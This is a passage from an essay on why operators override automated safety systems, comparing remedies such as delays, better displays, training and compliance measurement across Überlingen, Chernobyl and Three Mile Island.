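Over Überlingen, even a 30-second delay would have effectively removed the override. At Chernobyl, a mandatory review before the staff changed the test might have stopped them from continuing at such low power. But once they had withdrawn most of the control rods, waiting would not have made the shutdown safe.

Better information is the most attractive remedy where people acted on a false belief, as they did at Three Mile Island. A better panel might have led the crew to leave the pumps on, while still letting them stop the pumps when necessary. But this remedy works only where people lack information. Pritchett and Fleming found that changing the display of surrounding traffic had no significant effect on compliance with TCAS, whereas a training program did. The Tupolev's crew could already see the Boeing on their display, but they lacked a clear rule and practice in following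 it.

At Chernobyl, telling operators about the flaw in the control rods might have kept them from withdrawing so many, but somebody also had to fix the rods, because no arrangement of overrides can make up for an emergency shutdown that raises the power.

Researchers will rarely be able to compare these remedies by counting accidents. Holbrook and colleagues report that in a system with one fatal accident in 10 million operations, a safety measure's effect could take up to six years to show up in the statistics. By then, thousands of other changes would have made that effect hard to isolate. Compliance is quicker to measure. IATA has worked with British Airways, Cathay Pacific and Japan Airlines to build the lenient scoring method into a database where airlines can compare how their pilots respond to TCAS. An airline could use it to learn within months whether new training had improved compliance,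 though it would still have to ask its pilots why they disobeyed.
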